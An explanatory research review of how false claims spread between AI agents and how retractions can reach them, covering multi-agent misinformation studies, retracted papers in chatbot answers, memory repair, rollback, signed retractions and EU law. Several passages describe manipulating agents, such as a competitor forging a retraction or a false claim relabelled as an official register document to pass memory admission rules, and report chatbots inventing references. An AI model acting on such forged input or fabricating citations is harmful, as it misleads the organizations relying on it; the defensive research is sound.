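Even if the purchasing agent corrects all its own notes and plans, it may already have told a supplier's AI system to expect an order for 2,400 filters, and that system may have told a warehouse agent to clear the shelves. The hospital's assistant can send its retraction to the purchasing agent, but it probably doesn't know that the other two systems exist. Each agent that repeated the figure would also have to repeat the retraction. If each did so 80 percent of the time, the retraction would get through two steps 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and five steps only 33 percent of the time.

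A claim can also survive in a weaker form. The supplier's system might write that some records show the hospital using 2,400 filters and others show 1,200. The next agent then still receives the wrong figure, even though the supplier's system didn't endorse it.

### Articles that become source material

*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated small communities in which language models wrote articles from a mix of sources, including their own earlier articles. Each of the twelve topics had a correct claim and a false one that differed in a single detail. For example, the correct claim about a NASA briefing on Mars placed it in Washington, and the false one placed it in Houston.

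Liu distinguishes whether an article contains the false claim from what position the article takes on it. The table illustrates the distinction with invented sentences about the briefing.

| Sentence in an article | Contains the false claim? | Position on the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| NASA held the briefing in Washington. | no | none |
| NASA held the briefing in Houston. | yes | endorsed |
| Reports that NASA held the briefing in Houston are wrong. | yes | rejected |
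| Some posts place the briefing in Houston, others in Washington. | yes | left unresolved |

The main measure, U, counts articles that contain the complete false claim and don't reject it. If P is 1 when the claim is present and R is 1 when the article rejects it, and both are otherwise 0, then:

U = P × (1 − R)

An article scores 1 whether it endorses Houston as the location or leaves the location unresolved, because either way the next writer receives a false location that nobody has ruled out.

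Each of four models had a separate community for every topic, with two writers per round for five rounds. A writer received twelve texts at a time. Eight were outside texts that took a side, and by design six of these made the false claim and two the correct one. Two more gave background. From the third round, the last two were the community's own articles from the previous round in one condition, and more outside texts in the other, three-quarters of which made the false claim.

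The table shows the results for the final round, in which each condition produced 96 articles.

| Articles that | Outside texts only | Own articles fed back | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| contain it and don't reject it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
| endorse it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
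| explicitly reject it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |

When the communities' own articles were reused as sources, more of the new articles contained the false claim, but fewer endorsed it. For the briefing, articles that mentioned Houston without rejecting it rose from six of eight to all eight, while those endorsing it fell from two to none. Counting only endorsements would have made this look like an improvement.

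The evidence for the overall pattern is thin, though. Only the rise in complete false claims is distinguishable from zero, and one model, Kimi K2.6, accounts for nearly all of it. Out of 24 Kimi articles, the number containing the false claim rose from 17 to 23. The other three models together started at 68 out of 72, which left almost no room for an increase, and ended at 69. Kimi also accounts for most of the fall in endorsements, but DeepSeek endorsed the claim more often when it was given its own work back.

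Liu then tested whether deleting the false detail from the returned articles would stop the next writer from repeating it. One article had said, "Most community posts place the event in Houston". The edited version said that most posts "place it in one location". The next writer still reproduced the original sentence word for word, because the outside sources named Houston. Across the twelve topics, 35 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it when the detail stayed in, and 36 of 48 did so when Liu removed it. In a repeat of the test, the count was 36 of 48 in both conditions.

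These counts may understate the effect deletion can have, because fewer than half of the returned articles met the conditions for an edit, and the comparison also includes the unedited ones. Deletion did stop one of the two models tested from repeating the error in one of three additional topics, which concerned a quotation.

More importantly, nobody in these communities retracted anything. The false claim kept arriving from outside, in three times as many texts as the correct one, so the experiment tests how a claim persists while new texts keep repeating it. The sentence about "most community posts" even accurately described what the writer had read. For the hospital, the result suggests that correcting the purchasing agent's records will do little if the supplier's system keeps sending the 2,400 figure back to it. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if every source stopped giving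 the old figure.

### Agents that argue with each other

A false claim might also stop spreading because other agents argue against it. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using groups of agents that all tried to answer correctly, although some had read a misleading passage. Three open-weight models (Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) answered factual questions, made moral judgments and chose which of two options fitted a gap in a sentence. When an agent worked alone, a relevant false passage lowered its accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points.

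When five agents debated the gap-filling questions, only 10 to 36 percent of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one, depending on the model and the group's make-up. Groups with a well-informed majority succeeded mostly by outvoting the misinformed agents rather than persuading them. Overall accuracy was 75 to 87 percent when no agent had read a false passage and 37 to 58 percent when all five had.

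The misinformed agents may have had good reason to keep their answers. The false passage stayed in their context throughout the debate, and nothing in their instructions suggested that it might be wrong. The questions described invented situations, so an agent couldn't check the passage against the facts and could reasonably treat it as information the others lacked. In some groups, most of the other agents had read the same passage. The researchers also chose passages for the debates that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer. These passages misled a single agent far more than the average passage did.

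In groups of three with one misinformed agent, well-informed agents that disagreed with another agent adopted its answer no more often when that agent was misinformed than when it was well-informed. The misinformed agent still had more influence, because it disagreed with the others more often. Other agents also adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62 percent of cases) than when it spoke first (0 to 17 percent).

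A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable helped the agents more than similar disclaimers have helped people. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the group decided by vote. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding another agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, possibly because the others had already settled on their answers.

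The 10 to 36 percent in these debates comes from agents responding to peers who disagreed, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents would accept a retraction. An agent facing a peer's conflicting claim may have good reason to prefer its own, but it loses its original reason for believing a claim when the author withdraws it. The purchasing agent could sensibly ignore another agent that merely doubted the figure of 2,400, but it shouldn't ignore a retraction from the assistant that had counted the filters.

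### Wrong messages that displace right answers

An agent with good evidence of its own should be harder to mislead. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one agent draft an answer and a second agent give the final one. The second agent also received the evidence it needed, such as the relevant paragraphs or a description of a database. The study used five models as the second agent and five sets of questions.

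The researchers first identified 2,667 cases in which the second agent could answer correctly from the evidence alone, meaning it was right in at least two of three attempts. When it also saw the draft, it got 297 of these wrong, or 11.1 percent. The rate reached 32 percent for the worst combination of model and question set. Since the draft was right in many of the 2,667 cases, the error rate after wrong drafts must have been higher than 11.1 percent. The researchers examined 82 of the changes from right to wrong, and in 77 of them the final answer matched the draft's particular mistake.

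Annotators read 60 of the second agent's reasoning traces and found that it typically cited the relevant evidence but still adopted the wrong answer. Describing the draft as an "unverified tool output" instead of a teammate's work made no detectable difference. Having the second agent answer once before it saw the draft didn't help either.

Two of the tests come close to a correction. In one, the researchers replaced a draft's wrong conclusion with the right one and left its citations and format in place. This improved accuracy in all eleven combinations they tried, although the second agent never saw the wrong version and so had nothing to take back. In the other, they added a note to the draft and compared different notes:

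- Saying where the error was helped most.
- A general warning helped less.
- Pointing to the wrong place didn't help.

People in the minibus experiment also did much better when a correction named the error than when it only mentioned that there had been one.

The researchers had to know where the mistake was to write the most useful note. A model that has found a mistake in its own output can locate it, but a peer that disagrees often can't. This is a reason to expect an explicit correction from the original model to work better than a peer's objection.

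Removing the draft entirely helped only when the draft was wrong. On three of the question sets, removal raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 points when the draft was wrong and lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points when the draft was right. Ignoring a colleague's drafts because of one mistake would therefore retract too much.

Most of the drafts came from GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. Drafts from stronger models still displaced some right answers, but fewer, because they contained fewer errors. Gong and colleagues tested only one handoff, so it's unknown whether a third agent would have caught the mistake or copied it again.

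### Retracted papers in AI answers

Retracted scientific papers provide a real-world test. When a journal withdraws a paper and publishes a notice, people and databases may already have copied, cited or summarized it. Language models then learn from that material or find it when they search.

Retraction notices are often missing from the data used to train models. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 115 of the 145 papers sampled (79 percent), the collection did not mention the retraction. Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for this kind of measurement, and an AI model did almost all of the checking. The matching method fell short of its target in the first check, but a larger check found that 145 of 150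 matches were correct.

A retracted paper's findings can still be true, for example if the paper was retracted as a duplicate. Among the papers that Gracia matched, the retraction notice cited errors or unreliable results for 27 percent, plagiarism for 11 percent and duplicate publication for 10 percent, and some notices gave several reasons. Models should still mention the retraction so that readers can find out the reason.

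Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini to rate the quality of 217 well-known papers from their titles and abstracts, 30 times each. Journals had retracted most of the papers, and the rest had corrections or other concerns. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions, corrections or concerns. The researchers also asked the model ten times about each of 61 claims from retracted papers, and it answered positively about two-thirds of the time. Some of the retractions were too recent to be in the model's training data, but that can't explain why it never mentioned the older ones.

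The later study that found a recognition rate of 12 to 18 percent, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, excluded these recent retractions and asked three offline models directly. When the models wrongly answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. They seem to have checked the text for a notice instead of recalling one. Three papers in a comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models, given the full text, correctly identified them as retracted in eight of nine attempts.

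Products that people use have done better than this, but not reliably. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked which study had reached each one. The retracted paper was the right answer, so the mistake was naming it without mentioning the retraction. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned a retraction in 46 or 47 (the paper gives both numbers). Grok 3 based 69 answers on them and mentioned a retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its answers.

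*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of nine free AI tools, which were asked five questions about each of 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. The first two questions asked for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles, the third for a summary of the paper, and the last two whether and why the journal had retracted it. A tool passed for a paper only if it handled all five questions correctly. ChatGPT 5 did best, passing for eight of the 15 papers, while three tools designed for research passed for none. In their answers to the first two questions, the tools included a retracted paper without a warning for between two and eight of the 15 topics. Even the tool with the lowest count may have left papers out for reasons other than their retraction.

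Chatbots also mislabel sound papers as retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of references and asked which had been retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, 50 of Boldt's sound papers, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18 percent of Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5 percent of the namesakes' papers. The chatbots had apparently learned that Boldt's work was suspect, but not which papers journals had retracted.

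The table compares these results. The tasks differ too much for a ranking of the systems.

| Test | Task | Retraction recognized or mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | rate a paper's quality | 0 of 6,510 reports |
| *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, three offline models | say whether a journal retracted a paper | 12–18% of papers |
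| Yao and colleagues, Grok 3 | name the study behind a conclusion | 46% of answers based on retracted papers |
| Yao and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o | name the study behind a conclusion | 62–64% of answers based on retracted papers |
| Metze and colleagues, 21 chatbots | pick out retracted papers from a list | fewer than half of the papers |
| Labenbacher and colleagues, nine tools | answer all five questions correctly | 0–53% of papers |

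All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Does searching for the notice help?

A model that can search should be able to find a retraction missing from its training data. None of these studies compared the same model with and without search, so we can't tell from them how much search helps. The best-performing systems in the table were online products, but they also differed from the offline models in many other ways.

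Search also won't help if the database is out of date. The three research tools, which were built to find papers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these tools use fixed databases that miss recent retractions, though they did not test this explanation. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay describes an informal trial that fits this explanation. Undermind, a research tool, missed one paper's retraction but reported another's. The difference was that only the second paper's title included the word "RETRACTED" in Undermind's records. The general web research modes of OpenAI and Gemini did well in the same trial.

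Models can identify the corrected version of a text when the versions are clearly labeled. Gracia showed five models 59 passages of EU law in two versions, as first published and as officially corrected, and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each version carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four models chose the corrected one 99 to 100 percent of the time. This was an easy test because the label practically gave the answer, but the result agrees with Nakayashiki's experiment on inherited warnings, in which agents nearly always followed a newer record once they had seen it.

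It is easy to overlook failures of this kind when measuring a system's overall accuracy. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that do scientific research:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

Retractions are so rare that a system citing broadly from the literature might often score about 0.998 even if it never checked for them, unless the test deliberately included topics with retracted papers.

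### Sending a retraction after the claim

None of the studies cited here tests what happens when a source model sends an explicit retraction to agents that have already passed its claim on. In Liu's communities, nobody withdrew the false claim. In Becker and colleagues' study, agents heard objections only from their peers, and in Gong and colleagues' experiment, agents received one draft and passed nothing on. Journals do issue explicit retractions, but the tests of retracted papers looked only at models' final answers, so they can't show where the notice was lost.

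A direct test could use a chain like the hospital's. The assistant would give the figure of 2,400 to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent would pass it to the supplier's system, which would pass it to the warehouse agent. The assistant would then retract the figure, but only to the purchasing agent. In comparison runs, the assistant would either never give the wrong figure or give it and never retract it.

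The researchers would need to record every message as well as the warehouse agent's final decision. If the warehouse agent still clears space for 2,400 filters, the purchasing agent may not have passed on the retraction. It may also have passed on a weaker version, such as a remark that the figure was disputed, much as the writers in Liu's communities turned false claims into reports of what others had said. Or the warehouse agent may have received a clear retraction and ignored it. Only this last case would be lingering reliance in the strict sense.

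## How can a system withdraw an answer from the agents that have used it?

To withdraw an answer completely, a system would need a record of which agents received it, what they concluded from it and what they did as a result. Agents rarely keep such records, so developers often start by changing what an agent reads. They add a notice, mark the stored answer as invalid or delete it.

### Notices, marks and deletion

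A notice works well if it reaches the agent and identifies the record it withdraws. The agents in Nakayashiki's experiment almost always followed the newer record once they had seen it. A general instruction is much less effective, as Park and colleagues found when they told models to judge from the remaining evidence.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) compares giving an agent an instruction with marking a record as invalid. Many memory systems mark a replaced record as invalid but keep it so that people can later check what the agent knew. For each of nine scenarios, the researchers stored a revoked policy, such as one that let a single reviewer approve a software release, and its replacement. They then searched the stored records with an ordinary question and gave the results to an agent, which chose between a safe action and the unsafe one that the old policy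 allowed.

Both Graphiti, with its default settings, and Mem0, with a normally inactive option switched on, returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. The agent received the text of both policies without dates or marks. The table shows how often nine models chose the unsafe action, with 1,620 trials in each row.

| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
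| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Search that skips records marked invalid | 0% |

The instruction couldn't help much because the text didn't show which policy was out of date. Skipping records marked as out of date solved the problem, but only where a mark existed. When Shen and colleagues gave the systems plain text announcing each new policy, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios, while Mem0 and two other systems never did. A fifth system, Zep, marked it in six but did not show the mark to the application. A retraction should therefore mark the old record directly instead of relying on the memory system to detect the change.

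Deleting the source record does not delete the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it and saved. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant 24 facts about a fictional supply chain, six of them wrong, and later corrected the wrong ones. The assistant answered 90.7 percent of later questions correctly when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6 percent when the researchers removed it.

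The damage was larger in a public test where each answer depends on a chain of facts. An outdated intermediate conclusion lowered the accuracy of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from 92.1 to 55.3 percent. Deleting it restored accuracy to the level of agents that had never stored it, so the residual share was about zero. The researchers could delete the conclusion because they knew exactly which conclusions depended on the corrected fact.

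### Keeping the reasons for each conclusion

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system keeps this information by giving each statement one or more justifications, each a list of other statements that together support it. A statement is "in" if the program currently accepts it, which requires everything in at least one of its justifications to be in. Otherwise it is "out", which means unsupported rather than false. Doyle also allowed a justification to require that some statement be out, so that a program could assume something until contrary information arrived.

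In the simple case without such assumptions, the program handles a withdrawn premise as follows:

1. Mark the premise out.
2. Find every statement whose current support depends on it, directly or through other statements, and mark these undecided.
3. Mark an undecided statement in if everything in one of its justifications is in.
4. Repeat the previous step until nothing changes, then mark the remaining undecided statements out.

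Suppose the hospital's assistant tells the purchasing agent that supplier A charges $9 a filter. The agent needs 1,200 filters and has a budget of $11,000. It places an order on Monday, and on Tuesday the assistant withdraws the price because it came from an expired offer.

| Statement | Justifications | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A charges $9 a filter | the assistant's answer | out |
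| 2. B charges $12 a filter | B's price list | in |
| 3. A hospital group's survey found A cheaper than B | the survey | in |
| 4. Summary: A is cheaper than B | 1 and 2 together, or 3 alone | in |
| 5. The filters will cost $10,800 | 1 and the quantity | out |
| 6. The order fits the budget | 5 and the budget | out |
| 7. The agent should order from A | 4 and 6 together | out |
| 8. The agent ordered from A on Monday | A's confirmation | in |

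The summary loses its first justification, but the survey still supports it, so it stays in. A program that deleted everything derived from the $9 price would have removed the summary too, which would be over-retraction. The cost has no other support, so it goes out, and the budget check and the decision also go out because they depend on it.

The program keeps the record of the order because the agent did place it. But the order no longer has a current reason behind it, which is a signal to check whether it should stand. If the correct price is $9.10, the filters cost $10,920, so the program restores the decision and nothing needs to be undone. If the price is $10, they cost $12,000, and someone has to cancel the order, reduce it or find another $1,000.

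The survey justifies keeping the summary only if the survey is independent. If the hospital group had copied its price from the assistant, statement 3 would depend on statement 1, and the system would withdraw the summary too. If the group had instead relied on the purchasing agent's summary, the survey and the summary would support each other. Marking both undecided before checking either keeps the system from retaining them on that basis alone.

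Agents that store free text rarely record such justifications. When a model writes "Supplier A is our cheapest option", the sentence contains no link to the price, the price list or the survey. All of these were in the model's context along with much else, and the program that saves the sentence can't determine which ones the model used or whether the survey alone would have been enough to support the claim.

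Asking agents to name their sources doesn't reliably reveal which shared beliefs they used. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told agents to declare any shared belief that a claim relied on. In one set of runs with Llama 3.1 8B, a text check found 818 statements that seemed to repeat a false claim. At least 666 of them cited no source and declared no shared belief.

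### Tracing what an agent derived

A provenance record contains less information than a justification, because it doesn't show which of a conclusion's sources would have been enough to support it. *MEMOREPAIR* describes a system that follows provenance links from a retracted source, withdraws everything derived from it, and then tries to rebuild each item from what remains. If the links are complete, the design guarantees that no outdated item stays in use. Six existing memory systems without this kind of repair left 70 to 94 percent of the affected items available.

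The guarantee weakens quickly when links are missing, because one missing link can hide every item derived through it. Losing 1 percent of links left 17.7 percent of affected items in use, and losing 5 percent left 61.8 percent. *REVISE* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which a system with incomplete provenance redoes more of the task or restarts it.

Withdrawing everything downstream can also make correct items unavailable. After corrections in a set of tool-use tasks, the system in *MEMOREPAIR* produced approved replacements for only 45 percent of the items it had some way to rebuild. The others stayed withdrawn, though some may still have been correct. In the supply-chain experiment, only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact needed repair.

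Chae and colleagues show that an agent can find nearly all the wrong conclusions without recording every link. For each conclusion, it needs to record a set of reasons that is enough to support it, which they call a certificate. For the summary about supplier A, the survey is a certificate. If the agent records only the survey, it won't reconsider the summary when the $9 price is withdrawn. If it records the two prices instead, it will reconsider the summary, then keep it after checking the survey again. The method works only if the agent can still find all the relevant evidence when it reconsiders.

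Recording only the reasons whose loss would, on its own, change the conclusion would be a mistake. Losing either the $9 price or the survey alone wouldn't change the summary, so the agent would record neither and would miss the problem if both later failed. In the experiment, the repair reached 83 to 85 percent of the outdated conclusions when it used records of this kind. It reached 98 to 100 percent when a language model chose the supporting facts, compared with 66 to 68 percent when the same number of links were chosen at random.

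In these tasks, logical rules often gave a conclusion more than one sufficient reason. In the public test, however, answers depended on every step in a chain, so almost everything downstream of a correction needed repair and selective records saved little.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested ways to correct an agent after a faulty memory had led it to a wrong answer. They created 150 such failures in shopping, travel and customer support, and identified the faulty memories for each repair method. Their own method traces what depended on those memories, keeps conclusions that have independent support and reruns the affected steps needed for the answer.

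| Repair | Failures fixed | Fixed failures that recurred | Sound memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies, rerun affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies, rerun all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

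The second column shows the results when the user's last request was repeated with the repaired memory. More than a quarter of the failures that selective repair had fixed came back, so a correct answer right after a repair is weak evidence that the memory is sound. Rerunning every step prevented most recurrences but took four times as many model calls.

The check for independent support is also looser than Doyle's. If a travel plan specifies a destination and a budget, one sound source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from the faulty memory. A justification in Doyle's system would have to include support for both. The benchmark barely tested the removal of derived memories, because 141 of the 143 candidates passed the check and the method deactivated neither of the other two.

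### Reversing an action

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't cancel the order for filters. *MemTxn* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's complete earlier state after a fault. If the hospital restored the purchasing agent's memory to its state on Sunday, the agent would lose the record of Monday's order and might order the filters again.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes research on errors that can occur when an agent restarts from a saved state. The agent may repeat an earlier request in slightly different words, and an outside service then treats it as new. The agent can end up paying twice or reusing a permission meant for one occasion. To prevent this, the system has to record actions it can't reverse and return the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

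When an action can't be erased, a later action may offset it. The purchasing agent could cancel the order before shipment, return the filters for a fee or sell the surplus to another hospital. Database designers use the same idea in "sagas", long transactions in which each step has a compensating step. Someone has to define the compensating steps in advance, and some actions have none. For example, if an agent sends a patient's file to the wrong person, it can't make that person forget the contents.

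It is therefore easier to catch a retraction before the agent acts. *REVISE* describes holding back the effects of tools until the system has checked them against the latest information. *MemTX* (2026) separates recording an observation, accepting it as a belief and acting on it, so a price could be good enough for a draft budget but not for an order. However, an agent that waits too long for a possible correction may miss a real offer.

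Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corrupted information had spread, or what resources it required.

### When an agent returns after a correction

An agent may also be paused when a retraction arrives. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed *TRACE*, a check for an agent that rejoins a team after the others have changed the plan. When the agent leaves, TRACE saves the part of the shared work the agent could see, along with its sources. When the agent returns, TRACE compares this record with everything that has changed since.

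TRACE first removes items that an update explicitly revoked or replaced. A model then looks for later events that might indirectly undermine the remaining items, and a second check examines each suspected conflict. An item can enter the agent's context only if the agent has permission to use it and the item has not expired, applies to the present task and has a recorded source. If the surviving items don't cover the agent's unfinished duties, TRACE blocks the return or starts the agent afresh.

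The researchers ran three benchmarks in which one agent left, four teammates changed the shared work and the first agent came back. The table shows results with a Qwen model on two of them. The STALE questions come from the half of that benchmark with indirect conflicts, like the one between the broken leg and the cycling. In ManBench-Return, the agent's old information was outdated in half of the cases and still valid in the rest. The table's MemTX results are for the researchers' own version of that system.

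| Method | STALE, correct answers | ManBench-Return, valid items kept | ManBench-Return, outdated items rejected | ManBench-Return, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reload all old memory | 5.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| Start with empty memory | 15.8% | 0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| MemTX | 30.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.8% |
| TRACE | 52.3% | 96.0% | 98.8% | 94.3% |

TRACE was the only one of these methods that both kept most valid items and rejected most outdated ones. But agents with empty memories answered slightly more questions correctly on ManBench-Return, so its questions seldom required the old information. The STALE result is better evidence that the check helps agents answer correctly. In a smaller comparison on STALE, however, CUPMem, which updates related memories as each remark arrives, got 80.6 percent correct, against 58.9 percent for TRACE. CUPMem used about 2 million tokens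 (the word fragments that models process) per case, four times as many as TRACE.

On the third benchmark, Memora, updates explicitly stated what they replaced, and TRACE gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods. An explicit retraction is most like this case. If it identifies the record it withdraws and the memory system applies the retraction, a returning agent may not need an elaborate check of that record. The agent would still need such a check for conclusions that the retraction doesn't mention.

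### What shared memory should admit

Fewer retractions would be needed if agents kept false claims out of shared memory. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, six agents read assigned sources over six rounds and proposed claims for a shared memory. An admission rule determined whether each claim was added, held for more evidence, kept private or left undecided. Another agent then answered a question using only the shared memory. The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models, including Claude Opus 5.

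When the store held one false claim and no competing true claim, the answering agent repeated the false claim 97 to 99 percent of the time. When the store also held a competing true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15 percent of cases and both answers in another 29 percent. The table shows the range across the four models for several admission rules.

| Admission rule | False answers | Correct answers, where the sources contained one |
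|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Admit if a cited source supports the claim and nothing visible contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Let a language model decide | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Require two independent sources | 11–18% | 17% |
| Require an authoritative type of source | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The last rule looks best, but it relies on how a source is labelled. When the researchers reworded a false claim and labelled the copy as an official register document, the answering agent gave the false answer 70 percent of the time. The rule requiring two sources rejected exact copies but usually counted a reworded copy as independent. A version given the true origin of every source rejected all the copies but still admitted most false claims from a separate source. Tracing claims to their origin keeps one mistake from counting as two pieces of evidence, but it doesn't show which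 claims are true.

The store had functions for contesting, demoting and replacing claims, but none of these rules used them to retract anything, and all 1,695 false claims that the rules admitted went uncorrected. The benchmark therefore measures how well the rules keep false claims out, and the high rate of repetition shows how important that is when nobody corrects them later.

### Copies held by several agents

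Deletion is harder when other agents have their own copies. According to a June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues, one fact may exist in raw logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and learned procedures. They found no work that formally defined how a deletion should spread through all of these and the resulting actions, with proof that nothing remained. Most research on deletion concerns removing data from a model's parameters, which does not remove a copy in another agent's notes.

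There is also little research on undoing changes across several agents, since nearly all work on consistent updates involves a single agent. Even within one consumer product, withdrawing information can be difficult. ChatGPT users can delete saved memories and past chats, but Ding and colleagues note that deletion works separately for memories, chat history, files and connected apps. The hospital and the supplier are separate companies, so the hospital can't search the supplier's database. It can only send a retraction and ask for confirmation. The supplier must then do the same with the warehouse, because the claim can spread again from any copy left uncorrected.

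To withdraw an answer, each agent that passed it on would have to have kept a list of its recipients. Such a list is sensitive. Long after a hospital and an insurer had deleted a patient's details, it might reveal that the hospital had sent them to the insurer. Some systems keep logs that nobody can alter, which helps auditors but conflicts with requests to erase personal data. A log could store an identifier instead of the content, but the pattern of links may still reveal something about the person.

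Storing links need not take much space. In the supply-chain experiment, code that logged them automatically added 384 bytes and 1.8 milliseconds per run. On short logical tasks, asking a DeepSeek model to identify the links used about 100,000 tokens per run and saved only 2,100 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. That could still be worthwhile where each repair takes hours or a mistake costs a lot of money.

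### False retractions

The more thoroughly agents obey retractions, the more damage a false one can do. A competitor of supplier A could send the purchasing agent a message withdrawing A's genuine price. If the agent automatically dropped everything based on that price, it might cancel a good order and pass the false notice to other agents.

The agent should verify that a retraction comes from whoever issued the original answer, or from someone with authority over it. A digital signature allows this, since only the holder of a secret key can produce it and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signed text should identify the answer, so that an attacker can't attach the notice to a different one. It should also carry a date and a unique number, so that an attacker can't resend the notice after the issuer has reinstated the answer.

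A signature establishes who sent the notice, but the sender can still be wrong. Software can also retract the wrong record even when no one is attacking it. An early version of a filter built by Shen and colleagues used the order of search results to judge which policy was newer. On one memory system, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0 to 100 percent. When the later version can't tell which policy is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

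Agents should be able to reverse a mistaken retraction. Doyle's system makes this easy because it marks retracted statements "out" instead of deleting them, and marks them "in" again when their support returns. In *MemTX*, revocation is final, so to restore a record an agent would presumably have to enter it again. Before a costly action such as cancelling an order, an agent could reasonably pause and ask a person to confirm the retraction.

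### Legal duties to pass on a correction

Two European laws impose duties that partly resemble this one. Under Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, an organization that corrects or erases personal data at a person's request, or restricts its use, must tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who the recipients are if the person asks.

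Article 19 of the GDPR applies to personal data, so it would cover a wrong diagnosis in a patient's record but not the price of an air filter. The organization that controls the data must notify recipients of a correction, whatever software it uses. Article 19 doesn't require recipients to trace the conclusions they drew from the data, though the GDPR separately requires them to keep personal data accurate.

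Article 20 of the EU AI Act concerns faulty systems rather than individual answers. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act's rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organizations using the system. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate and notify the authorities. An ordinary purchasing assistant would probably not count as high-risk, and Article 20 does not require providers to contact everyone who received a wrong answer.

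The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. Providers should check which timetable is in force.
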